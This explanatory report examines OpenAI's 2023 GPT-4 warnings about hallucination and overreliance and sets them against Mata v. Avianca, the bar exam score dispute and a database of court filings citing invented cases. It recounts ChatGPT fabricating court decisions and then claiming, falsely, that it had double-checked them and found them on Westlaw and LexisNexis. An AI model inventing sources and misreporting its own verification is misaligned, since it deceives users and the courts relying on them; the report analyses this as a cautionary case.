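# GPT-4's 2023 warnings about hallucination and overreliance, compared with later failures in courts, customer service and professional work

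## What did OpenAI warn about when it released GPT-4?

On March 14, 2023, the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that writes text in reply to text. Paying users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, got access at launch, and other companies could join a waiting list to build products on the model. OpenAI also published a system card, a document that describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The card covers a dozen kinds of risk, from weapons to privacy. Two of them can affect anyone who asks the model an everyday question. The model produces false statements that look true, and people may trust it too much to catch them.

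Two later rulings bear on those warnings. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* after the lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed. Both episodes began before GPT-4 came out, so neither is a simple case of GPT-4 failing as OpenAI had predicted. Judging the warnings against these and later cases requires knowing what OpenAI claimed in March 2023 and what evidence it had.

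### How OpenAI trained and tested the model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes two stages of training. The model first learned to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, which contains both true and false statements. OpenAI then adjusted it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A separate "reward model" learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI tuned GPT-4 towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Most comparisons in the card are with GPT-3.5, the previous generation.

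GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI tested and changed it until launch. As part of this work, the company engaged more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Their fields included law, education, healthcare and the study of how people use computers. They tested early versions of the model and versions with some safeguards in place. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

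Red teaming is also a limited test of excessive trust, because red teamers expect the model to fail and look for failures, while the warning concerns people who expect it to be right. A legal specialist probing the model can establish that it invents legal authorities, but not how often a busy lawyer would notice.

### Hallucination, overreliance and automation bias

Hallucination is output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. OpenAI divided it into two forms. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the model is told to use only a supplied text but adds information from outside it, such as a detail in a summary that isn't in the original article. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world, made without reference to any supplied text. For example, a user might ask for court rulings on lost luggage and receive the name and date of a ruling that no court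 gave. Open-domain hallucinations are harder to check, because the user has to search for a ruling that may not exist instead of comparing a summary with an article they already have.

OpenAI used "overreliance" to mean trusting or depending on a model so much that its mistakes go unnoticed. For example, an accountant over-relies on a model if they copy its account of a tax rule into a client's letter without checking the rule, and so pass on an error. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a literature review that OpenAI cited on this point, draws on about 60 papers from several fields and defines overreliance as users starting to accept incorrect AI outputs. This definition is narrower than OpenAI's and easier to work with, because a researcher can give people wrong answers and count how many they accept, whereas excessive trust is harder to measure.

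Psychologists had for decades studied a closely related problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire, although every other instrument reads normal. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had none. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

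Overreliance, as OpenAI uses the term in the GPT-4 system card, overlaps heavily with automation bias but also includes a slower process in which people who lean on the model lose skills or never acquire them. BetaNews' *The real risks of OpenAI's GPT-4* treats the two terms as synonyms. Language models also give a different kind of advice from a cockpit alarm, which is a short signal that a pilot can compare with a gauge. They produce paragraphs of explanation, and the explanation can itself be false.

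### Seven claims that later events can check

OpenAI set out its warnings in two short sections of the card, 2.2 on hallucinations and 2.13 on overreliance. Neither contains a legal example. Between them they make at least seven claims definite enough to compare with what happened afterwards:

1. Fluent and mostly accurate text hides errors.
2. Errors can become more dangerous as models become more truthful.
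3. Users without expertise in a subject have difficulty spotting errors in it.
4. Users check less as their trust in the model grows.
5. Dependence on the model can erode skills or stop new ones from forming.
6. Hedging, meaning wording in which the model signals doubt or recommends checking, may itself raise trust.
7. Protection against overreliance depends heavily on those who build products on the model.

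OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 still made up facts and "doubled down" on wrong information, and that it often did so more believably than earlier models. The company attributed this to GPT-4's authoritative tone and to its false statements appearing among many detailed and accurate ones. The second reason is more troubling for careful readers, because someone who checks three statements in a memo and finds them correct has reasonable grounds for trusting the fourth, and those grounds get stronger as the model gets more accurate.

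OpenAI itself called the claim about truthfulness counterintuitive. Its reasoning was that users try the model on subjects they know something about, find it reliable there, and carry that trust over to subjects where they cannot judge. Whether this makes a better model more harmful overall depends on two quantities, which the card does not separate. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *m* the share of wrong answers that users miss. The share of answers that do damage is then roughly *e* × *m*. Suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its users miss a quarter of those. Five errors get through. If its successor gets only 10 in 100 wrong but its users, now more trusting, miss six in ten, six get through. With a smaller loss of vigilance the total would have fallen. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

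The claim can mean that each remaining error is more likely to go unnoticed by the user, which requires only that *m* rises. It can also mean that total harm rises, which requires *m* to grow by a larger factor than *e* shrinks. OpenAI's wording, that hallucinations "can become more dangerous", fits either reading. The first reading is weaker and much more plausible as a general rule. Evidence for it would not show that better models do more harm, and a fall in the number of errors would not refute it.

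OpenAI warned that users might rely too much on GPT-4 because they trusted it and became less vigilant, failed to supervise it as the particular use required, or were working in an unfamiliar field. If unfamiliarity were the main problem in the court cases, people representing themselves would file the invented decisions, and trained lawyers would catch them. When a lawyer files an invented decision in an area of law they know well, it is better evidence that trust made them less vigilant.

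OpenAI's claim about declining checks is the only one of the seven for which it cited outside research, a review by Passi and Vorvoreanu. The review appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, so it could not draw on studies of how the public uses chatbots. Research on other kinds of AI advice is consistent with the claim. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024), for example, cites work from 2022 in which people put in less mental effort when they had AI advice. But less effort at a single sitting doesn't show that people check less over time, which is what OpenAI claimed. OpenAI also predicted that overreliance would probably increase as a model became more capable and more widely used.

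The warning about skills is the most tentative. OpenAI wrote that dependency "may hinder" the development of new skills or lead to the loss of important ones, but gave no source or time frame. This warning would also take the longest to test, because nobody could observe the loss of a professional skill in the first months after a product's release.

OpenAI listed hedging language among its existing defenses against overreliance. A few paragraphs later, it reported that some of its early studies suggested hedging may instead increase overreliance, because users may come to trust a model that seems cautious. Hedging some answers can also make the rest seem certain. OpenAI added that GPT-4 does not always admit its limits accurately and that users may stop noticing hedges after a while. It did not publish the studies or give their size or design. A later research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar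 and Vorvoreanu (2024) found that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce overreliance, but it cautions that such measures can backfire.

OpenAI wrote that reducing overreliance "especially depends on downstream interventions by developers", by which it meant the companies building on its model. In this report, "developer" refers to OpenAI, and "deployer" refers to a company that offers a service built on the model, such as an airline that puts a chatbot on its website. OpenAI was also a deployer, since it sold access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT from the start. Its advice to deployers therefore also applied to ChatGPT, the product that most people would use.

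### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reported in the card that the launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. For the open-domain test, staff collected real answers flagged as not factual, reviewed them and, where possible, compiled a correct set to compare new answers against. For the closed-domain test, the company used human graders and also instructed GPT-4 itself to judge whether an answer contained made-up information.

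Both results are differences between two models' scores on tests that OpenAI designed and ran, so users cannot tell from them how often to expect an error. The launch materials do allow an estimate of the error rate on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. On its launch page, OpenAI stated that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on these tests, while OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the gain as 19 percentage points. The two figures agree if the 40% is a relative improvement. In that case, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so GPT-4 still failed roughly a third of the time. The questions were adversarial, chosen to be hard for a model, so the failure rate in everyday use would have been lower, but nobody outside the company could work out how much lower from what it published.

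OpenAI reported a similar result on TruthfulQA, a public test made up of questions with tempting wrong answers, such as common misconceptions. It said its work on hallucinations had raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. On multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 was highly calibrated after the first stage of training and much less so after the second. The second stage also produced most of the gain on TruthfulQA, so the released model was right more often, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers needed checking.

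The card gives no measurement of overreliance, although OpenAI described building automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and published charts of how often its models misbehaved on sensitive and disallowed requests. The technical report's credits name a lead for "economic impact and overreliance evaluations" and list three people under "overreliance analysis", but the only trace of their work in the card is the mention of early studies on hedging.

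A practical reason for the gap is that overreliance is harder to measure than hallucination. Hallucination is a property of the model's output, so a developer can test for it by running the model on a set of questions. Overreliance occurs in people, so measuring it requires participants, a realistic task and some deliberately wrong answers, and the results depend on who the participants are and what is at stake for them. This difficulty doesn't change the fact that most of the claims were informed predictions when OpenAI published them.

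### The safeguards, and an odd use of refusals

To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and added comparisons based on them to the reward model's training data. This is sensible, but users can only flag errors they notice, so the method collects the least data on the most convincing errors.

For closed-domain hallucinations, OpenAI used GPT-4 to correct its own answers. The model answered a request, then listed any hallucinations in its answer. If it found any, it rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If it found none in the new version, OpenAI kept the two answers as a training example of worse and better. Otherwise, the process repeated up to five times. OpenAI noted that the new answers were free of hallucinations according to GPT-4.

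The defenses against overreliance were of a different kind. They consisted mainly of documentation, the hedging language already described, and recommendations to deployers. OpenAI asked deployers to:

- give users detailed documentation of what a system can and cannot do;
- avoid misleading claims about it, including any suggestion that it is human;
- consider how changes in its tone or apparent personality might affect users;
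- tell users that they need to evaluate its output critically.

These were suggestions. The overreliance section sets no condition that a deployer had to meet before offering a product.

OpenAI also listed two changes to the model itself. One was better "steerability", meaning that GPT-4 could infer what users wanted without elaborate instructions. The other was refusal training, which made the model stricter in rejecting requests that broke OpenAI's content policy and more willing to answer those it could safely fulfill. OpenAI said this was partly to discourage users from disregarding refusals. Refusal training is a strange remedy for overreliance, because a request for legal precedents breaks no content policy, so the model would answer it, and the answer may be false. A charitable reading is that people learn to ignore warnings from a model that refuses harmless requests, and that fewer,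 better-founded refusals would keep those warnings credible. Even so, the measure protects users only when the model declines to answer.

OpenAI describes one more safeguard only in an appendix. During training, it used GPT-4 to grade answers against a written rubric and rewarded those that met it. For regulated advice, which covers medical and legal questions, a good answer had to disclaim professional expertise, use conditional wording such as "you could", and encourage the user to consult a professional. Specific drug dosages and direct instructions were marked down. The rubric also excluded erroneous answers, but it gave the grader no correct answer to compare against, so an invented statute with the right disclaimers could well have passed. In effect, OpenAI was training the model to sound cautious, which its own early studies suggested might increase trust.

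OpenAI's position on legal uses was also somewhat inconsistent. Elsewhere in the system card, it said its usage policies prohibited using its models to offer legal or health advice. Yet it was training GPT-4 to handle legal questions in an approved style, and a legal product built on the model was already on the market.

### The bar exam result

That product was CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers from the legal technology company Casetext, which also had a part in the most widely repeated claim of the launch. OpenAI announced in the first paragraph of its launch page that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Much further down the same page, OpenAI said that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts and advised taking "great care" with its output in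 high-stakes settings.

The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298, or about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5 scored 213. Legal scholars Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito ran the test with Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao of Casetext. LawNext (2023) reported that Casetext had recently launched a product called CoCounsel and had confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. Casetext's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent check of the score, though it does not make the score wrong.

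*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examined the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4's bar exam score. OpenAI cited no source for the figure, and the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez traced the likely origin to unofficial conversion charts for the Illinois bar exam. The February 2019 chart places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than candidates overall. Among July candidates, the same score is at the 68th percentile.

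Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time exam takers, and among those of them who passed. To do this, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, took its average and spread from official data, and calculated the share of candidates who would score below GPT-4.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
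| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper gives 48th in its abstract and 45th in its results table.) The gap between the columns is more informative than the overall figure, because it shows that GPT-4 did well on multiple-choice questions but poorly at writing compared with qualified lawyers. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original team graded the written part, so the scores in the right-hand column may still be too high.

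The original researchers reject these conclusions, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Other doubts do not depend on the percentile. OpenAI reported that it had checked for exam questions in the training data and recorded the lower score where it found some, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that nobody outside the company can verify that there was no contamination. *Caveat Lector* (2024) calls the performance impressive but objects that a single pass is little evidence of how the model would handle real legal problems. Despite these doubts, GPT-4 scored well above 273, the highest passing mark in any state that uses the exam, and its predecessor did not come close.

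The exam's omissions are more relevant to the card's warnings than the percentile is. Candidates choose among printed answers, write essays on general legal principles, and complete practical tasks using supplied materials. They never have to find a precedent and show that it exists. A model could therefore do well on the exam and still invent court decisions, and its score would give a lawyer no reason to suspect this.

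Lawyers nonetheless read about the result under headlines such as the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. In a March 2023 news story by Karen Sloan, the exam's makers responded that lawyers have skills from education and experience that "AI cannot currently match". Martínez argues that inflated estimates may lead both lawyers and people without lawyers to rely on AI where they should not. This argument applies the card's account of how trust spreads between tasks to OpenAI's publicity, but Martínez did not measure whether anyone relied on GPT-4 because of the exam result.

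The warnings also reached the legal profession. A client briefing from a large law firm, Morrison Foerster's *GPT-4 Release*, repeated the advice to take "great care" and quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-4 as "an amplifying tool" that is not perfect. An article in the National Law Review went further than the system card and explained that, for lawyers, its warnings meant users might mistake wholly fabricated precedents for real ones. A lawyer in 2023 could easily have found both these warnings and the message about the exam, but the exam message was far easier to remember.

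### Other developers in 2023

OpenAI's competitors gave similar warnings about false output that year but wrote less about trust. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in July 2023, acknowledged that its models still got facts wrong and made things up to fill gaps in their knowledge. It advised against using them on their own where a wrong answer could cause harm. For example, it said a model might support a lawyer but should not replace one, and a person should review the model's work. At launch, Anthropic also advertised a score of 76.5% on the multiple-choice section of the bar exam, almost the same as GPT-4's.

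Meta, which released its Llama 2 models the same month for others to download and adapt, listed a tendency to hallucinate among their limitations. It told deployers to do their own safety testing for each application. That gave deployers even more responsibility than OpenAI did, as one would expect, since Meta gives up control of a model when it releases it this way. Neither company devoted a section to overreliance. Of the three, OpenAI explained most fully how users come to trust a model and check its output less, though it had published no more evidence for this than the others had.

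## What happened in Mata v. Avianca?

American judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, known as precedents, so lawyers cite decisions that support their client's position. A citation shows where a decision is printed. Westlaw's *Mata v Avianca Inc* (2025), a legal database's copy of the sanctions ruling in this case, has the citation 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, which means page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement. The Federal Supplement prints decisions of federal trial courts. "F.3d" refers to the third series of the Federal Reporter, which covers the federal appeals courts.

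Judges rely on citations because no court has time to research every argument itself. The lawyer vouches that the decision exists and supports the point, the opposing lawyer has an incentive to check, and the judge can read the decision to see whether it applies. Invented decisions are unusual among a language model's false statements because anyone with a good database can expose one by looking up the volume and page, without expert judgment.

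### A late lawsuit and a gap in the research

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* describes an ordinary injury claim. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata first sued in July 2020, but Avianca's bankruptcy put that suit on hold, and the parties later dropped it so that he could file again. He did so in February 2022, almost two and a half years after the flight. Avianca moved the case to federal court and, in January 2023, asked Castel to dismiss it as too late. Mata's lawyers needed precedents to argue that a bankruptcy "tolls", or pauses, the deadline.

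Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practiced for about 30 years, mostly handling injury and workers' compensation claims in New York's state courts. He wasn't admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed what Schwartz wrote. Their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used a research service called Fastcase rather than its costlier rivals, Westlaw and LexisNexis. A billing error had cut off the firm's full access to federal cases, according to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the defense brief that lawyers for Schwartz and the firm later filed.

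In February 2023, before GPT-4 was publicly available, Schwartz used ChatGPT. He knew about it from his children and press articles, and thought it was a kind of "super search engine". OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and had already warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" in its November 2022 launch announcement.

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy tolled the time limit. It gave a general account of the law and agreed with the argument, without citing any decisions. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". In the requests Castel quoted, Schwartz sought help with only one side of the argument and never asked whether any court had ruled the other way. ChatGPT tends to give people what they ask for, and these requests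 did little to prompt it to answer that no such decisions existed.

### From the March brief to the June order

On March 1, 2023, LoDuca filed the brief and declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true. He had looked it over for style and grammar but had read none of the decisions it cited. Schwartz had not read them in full either, because ChatGPT had given him only summaries and excerpts.

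OpenAI released GPT-4 and its system card on March 14.

The next day, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support the points for which Mata's side cited them. They named seven of the missing decisions. Avianca's lawyers had a motive to check the citations and the tools to do so, and the ordinary course of the lawsuit had exposed the problem in two weeks. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and later testified that he had assumed the decisions might be unpublished or hard to get.

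Castel's own search also failed. On April 11 and 12, he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca sent a letter asking for another week, saying he was on vacation. Schwartz was actually the one on vacation, and LoDuca knew that when he signed the letter.

On April 25, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with eight decisions attached. Schwartz had printed two real ones from Fastcase and had gone back to ChatGPT for the text of the other six. In the affidavit, LoDuca attributed the text to an unnamed "online database", cautioned that it might be incomplete, and stated that he could not locate the ninth decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, in a timeline built from the court file, that several of the attachments were scanned screenshots that still showed part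 of ChatGPT's interface.

A day later, Avianca's lawyers wrote to the court that they had searched for two of the opinions by citation and by docket number (the number a court gives each case) and found neither. On May 4, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him. The first admission came on May 25, when Schwartz wrote in his *Affidavit* (2023) that ChatGPT was the source of six nonexistent decisions. He wrote that he had been "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false" and that LoDuca had no part in the research. Castel then extended the proceedings to Schwartz and the firm.

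At the hearing on June 8, Castel questioned the two lawyers for nearly two hours. Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, reported that Castel asked LoDuca whether he had done anything to make sure the cases existed, and that LoDuca said no. On June 22, Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, payable to the court. He also required them to send letters about the sanctions to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He did not order an apology, because he thought a forced one would not be sincere. Castel also dismissed Mata's lawsuit because it was filed too late, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

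The March brief was filed 13 days before GPT-4's release, so it is evidence that the risk had already caused harm when OpenAI described it. By April 25, the card had been public for six weeks. Nothing suggests that Schwartz had read it, and by then he had much more specific warnings from Avianca and the court. Paying ChatGPT users could choose GPT-4 by April, but Castel referred only to "ChatGPT", so we can't tell from his opinion which model wrote the attachments.

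### What was wrong with the Varghese opinion

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was the most useful of the six invented cases for Mata because it appeared to decide exactly the point his lawyers needed. It looked like a ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South, with a docket number in the usual format and the names of three real judges. Two of the judges sit on that court and the third sits on the Fifth Circuit, though Maulsby and colleagues noted that an asterisk beside the third name could have indicated a visiting judge.

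The story in the invented Varghese opinion made no sense. It began as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then became a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had denied him boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Anish filed for one type of bankruptcy and later, without explanation, was in another. The text broke off without a conclusion. At the hearing, Castel read aloud some lines from one of the invented opinions and asked Schwartz to agree that they were "legal gibberish".

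The citation for *Varghese* was also wrong. Page 1339 of volume 925 falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another appeals court, and the docket number belongs to a case against the US Attorney General. In the *Varghese* opinion, Castel found six citations to decisions that don't exist, at least as cited. Several other citations led to real decisions that did not support the point or did not contain the quoted words. These errors take longer to detect than invented citations, because the reader has to open the decision and read it. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another invented decision, cited itself as a precedent.

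The names and formatting in *Varghese* fit OpenAI's warning about errors set among accurate details, but the reasoning does not. Castel thought that reading just the opening passages would have exposed the fabrication. But when Schwartz wrote the March brief, he had only short excerpts and favorable quotations, which are easier to believe than a full opinion. The longer text he got from ChatGPT in April contradicted itself, which gave him better evidence of the fabrication than the excerpts had.

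An invented case can go unnoticed just because it is formatted like a real one. The lawyers defending Schwartz included three of the fake decisions in the list of authorities in the first version of their own brief, although they soon caught and corrected the mistake.

### Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real

In the best-known part of the story, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for the source, it apologized for the earlier confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave a similar assurance about the other cases. Schwartz attached screenshots of the exchange to his May affidavit, and KSL's *Lawyer apologizes for fake court citations from ChatGPT* reproduces it.

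ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and, as Willison explained, had no means of doing so. It produces a likely continuation of the conversation, and when someone asks "are you sure?", a likely reply is that the speaker has checked. OpenAI described this doubling down in the GPT-4 card. A chatbot's assurance that it is accurate is therefore useless, because it can generate that assurance in the same way it generated the original error.

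It is much less clear that this exchange misled anyone. In May, Schwartz presented it as an assurance he had relied on, implying that he had asked before filing. In a June 6 declaration, he said he had asked only after the May 4 order, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Maulsby and colleagues gave the later account in their statement of facts, but in their argument they wrote that Schwartz had seen no need to doubt the assurance "at the time". Castel counted these shifting explanations against Schwartz. If the June version is correct, ChatGPT's most quoted answers came after both false filings, so they caused neither.

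When the court demanded copies of the cited cases in April, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for them instead of finding a law library with Westlaw, so he was relying on the source in question to verify its own output. This step is less famous, but it is better evidence of misplaced trust.

### Why the court found bad faith

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs, files or later advocates a paper in federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. If an opponent requests sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, and the judge can punish conduct that was objectively unreasonable. In this case, Judge Castel raised the matter himself, so binding precedent allowed sanctions only if he found subjective bad faith, which depends on the lawyer's state of mind.

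Maulsby and colleagues argued that this standard protected Schwartz because bad faith required actual knowledge that the decisions were false, which he lacked. They added that he was unlikely to have attempted a fraud that any lawyer would expect others to uncover quickly. Castel accepted that negligence and foolishness were not enough to show bad faith. But he applied the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats a person as knowing something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoid confirming it.

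Castel found that the two lawyers first acted in bad faith at different points. LoDuca did so with the March filing. A poor inquiry might have been merely unreasonable, but he had made none, although he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and had limited research tools. LoDuca then swore to the April affidavit with no basis and lied about the vacation.

Schwartz's violation lay in the April affidavit. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable", which would not have met the standard. But Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without success and did not disclose this. Castel noted that the testimony leaves open whether he made the search before the March brief or only before the April affidavit. Schwartz had also read Avianca's reply and understood from the April orders that the court could not find the decisions either. His later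 statements made matters worse. In May, he wrote that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but at the hearing he conceded that, apart from a failed attempt on Fastcase, he had used only ChatGPT.

Castel said the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. He also wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The sanctions were therefore for failing to check ChatGPT's output and for the false statements that followed. The firm shared the penalty because Rule 11 makes firms jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances.

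The sum was modest because the rule is meant to deter rather than compensate. Castel took into account the lawyers' remorse, their clean disciplinary records, the training their firm had arranged and the extensive publicity. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs.

### OpenAI's warnings and the case for plain negligence

Several facts of the case resemble what OpenAI described in the GPT-4 system card. Schwartz was working outside his field, on an unfamiliar treaty and bankruptcy question. ChatGPT's tone was confident and friendly. It answered requests for cases with "Certainly!" and ended one reply with a line expressing hope that it had helped. It also repeated its error when Schwartz questioned it.

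The case matches OpenAI's warning less closely than it first appears. Schwartz did not need to understand the Montreal Convention to discover that *Varghese* was missing from volume 925, because a lawyer of 30 years can look up a citation in any field. He testified that he thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department", but Castel did not believe him. His unfamiliarity with ChatGPT mattered more than his unfamiliarity with the law. He had tried ChatGPT only once or twice before, for fun, so the gradual loss of vigilance that OpenAI described cannot explain his trust. That trust seems to have come from news coverage and from a career spent using databases that do not invent cases.

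Many observers saw simple carelessness. In the newsletter *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, legal commentator Lat (2023) called the two lawyers "boneheads" who had not meant to mislead anyone. After the ruling, the firm said it disagreed with the finding of bad faith and called the episode a "good-faith mistake". On this view, a lawyer failed to check a source, as lawyers sometimes do, and it matters little that the source was a new kind.

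This explains LoDuca's conduct almost completely. He never used ChatGPT and relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He would presumably have signed the same brief if Schwartz had taken the cases from a careless assistant.

Weak legal research usually turns up irrelevant or unhelpful decisions, or nothing at all. Schwartz had found nothing on Fastcase, and an ordinary search engine would probably have given him the same result, so he would have known that he had no support. ChatGPT instead gave him invented decisions that appeared to say exactly what he wanted. According to Fortune (2023), he told the court that he thought ChatGPT was getting the cases from a source he could not access. On that assumption, failing to find one of them, *Varghese*, elsewhere showed only that the other databases were incomplete. His reasoning is an example of automation bias, which helps explain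 why he didn't check properly, but he was also negligent because he should have done so.

This explanation's main weakness is its heavy reliance on the testimony of a man facing sanctions. Castel rejected part of that testimony, finding it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still could not imagine, just before the May 4 order, that ChatGPT had invented several cases. The record of his prompts supports the explanation more firmly for the March brief, because it shows him asking for authorities as a lawyer would ask a database. Willison doubted the innocent account of the April affidavit. In late May, he found it surprisingly hard to make ChatGPT expand *Varghese* into a full opinion without obvious warnings, and suspected that the April attachments might be a deliberate cover-up, though he acknowledged that the product could have changed since Schwartz used it. Castel found that Schwartz avoided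 confirming what he had strong reason to suspect, but did not find that he set out to forge opinions. Overreliance therefore explains the March brief well but the April affidavit poorly.

OpenAI itself was the deployer in this case, and ChatGPT's homepage warned that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Maulsby and colleagues objected that the same is true of almost any web search, and that the warning would not lead a reasonable person to expect entire court decisions to be fictional. When they put Schwartz's original questions to ChatGPT again in June 2023, the answers came with substantial disclaimers about their reliability, which had not appeared in February.

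## How often do fabricated citations reach courts, and who files them?

At least two similar cases preceded Castel's June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*. In April, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission co-written with ChatGPT. In May, an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited authorities that did not exist. Both cases appear in a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. The database listed 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled Charlotin on November 23.

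Researchers, journalists and at least one federal appeals court have used Charlotin's total to measure the problem. It is the best measure available, but it leaves out many of the false citations in court filings.

### What counts as a case

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he describes as a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

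The early entries show that the rule is applied loosely. The Brazilian lawyer had filed a "fable" written with ChatGPT, not a fabricated citation. The Australian court only suggested that AI might have helped with the man's submissions. An entry from Manchester rests on a report in a legal magazine, and Charlotin notes that there may have been no formal decision.

Most entries involve fabricated citations, but the total is easy to misread as a count of lawyers' filings. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* attributed all 129 cases then in the database to lawyers, but at least three of the earliest entries involve self-represented litigants (people who go to court without a lawyer).

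### Growth, and a possible fall in 2026

The Decoder's count dates from May 2025. By late December, the database had 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 2,184 entries when Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October 2026. The right-hand column below shows the average number of entries Charlotin added per day since the previous count.

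| Date | Entries | Added per day |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in the American South, said the problem of fabricated citations was "getting worse—not better". Nine months later, Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, all things considered. He had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributed the decline largely to better models and tools.

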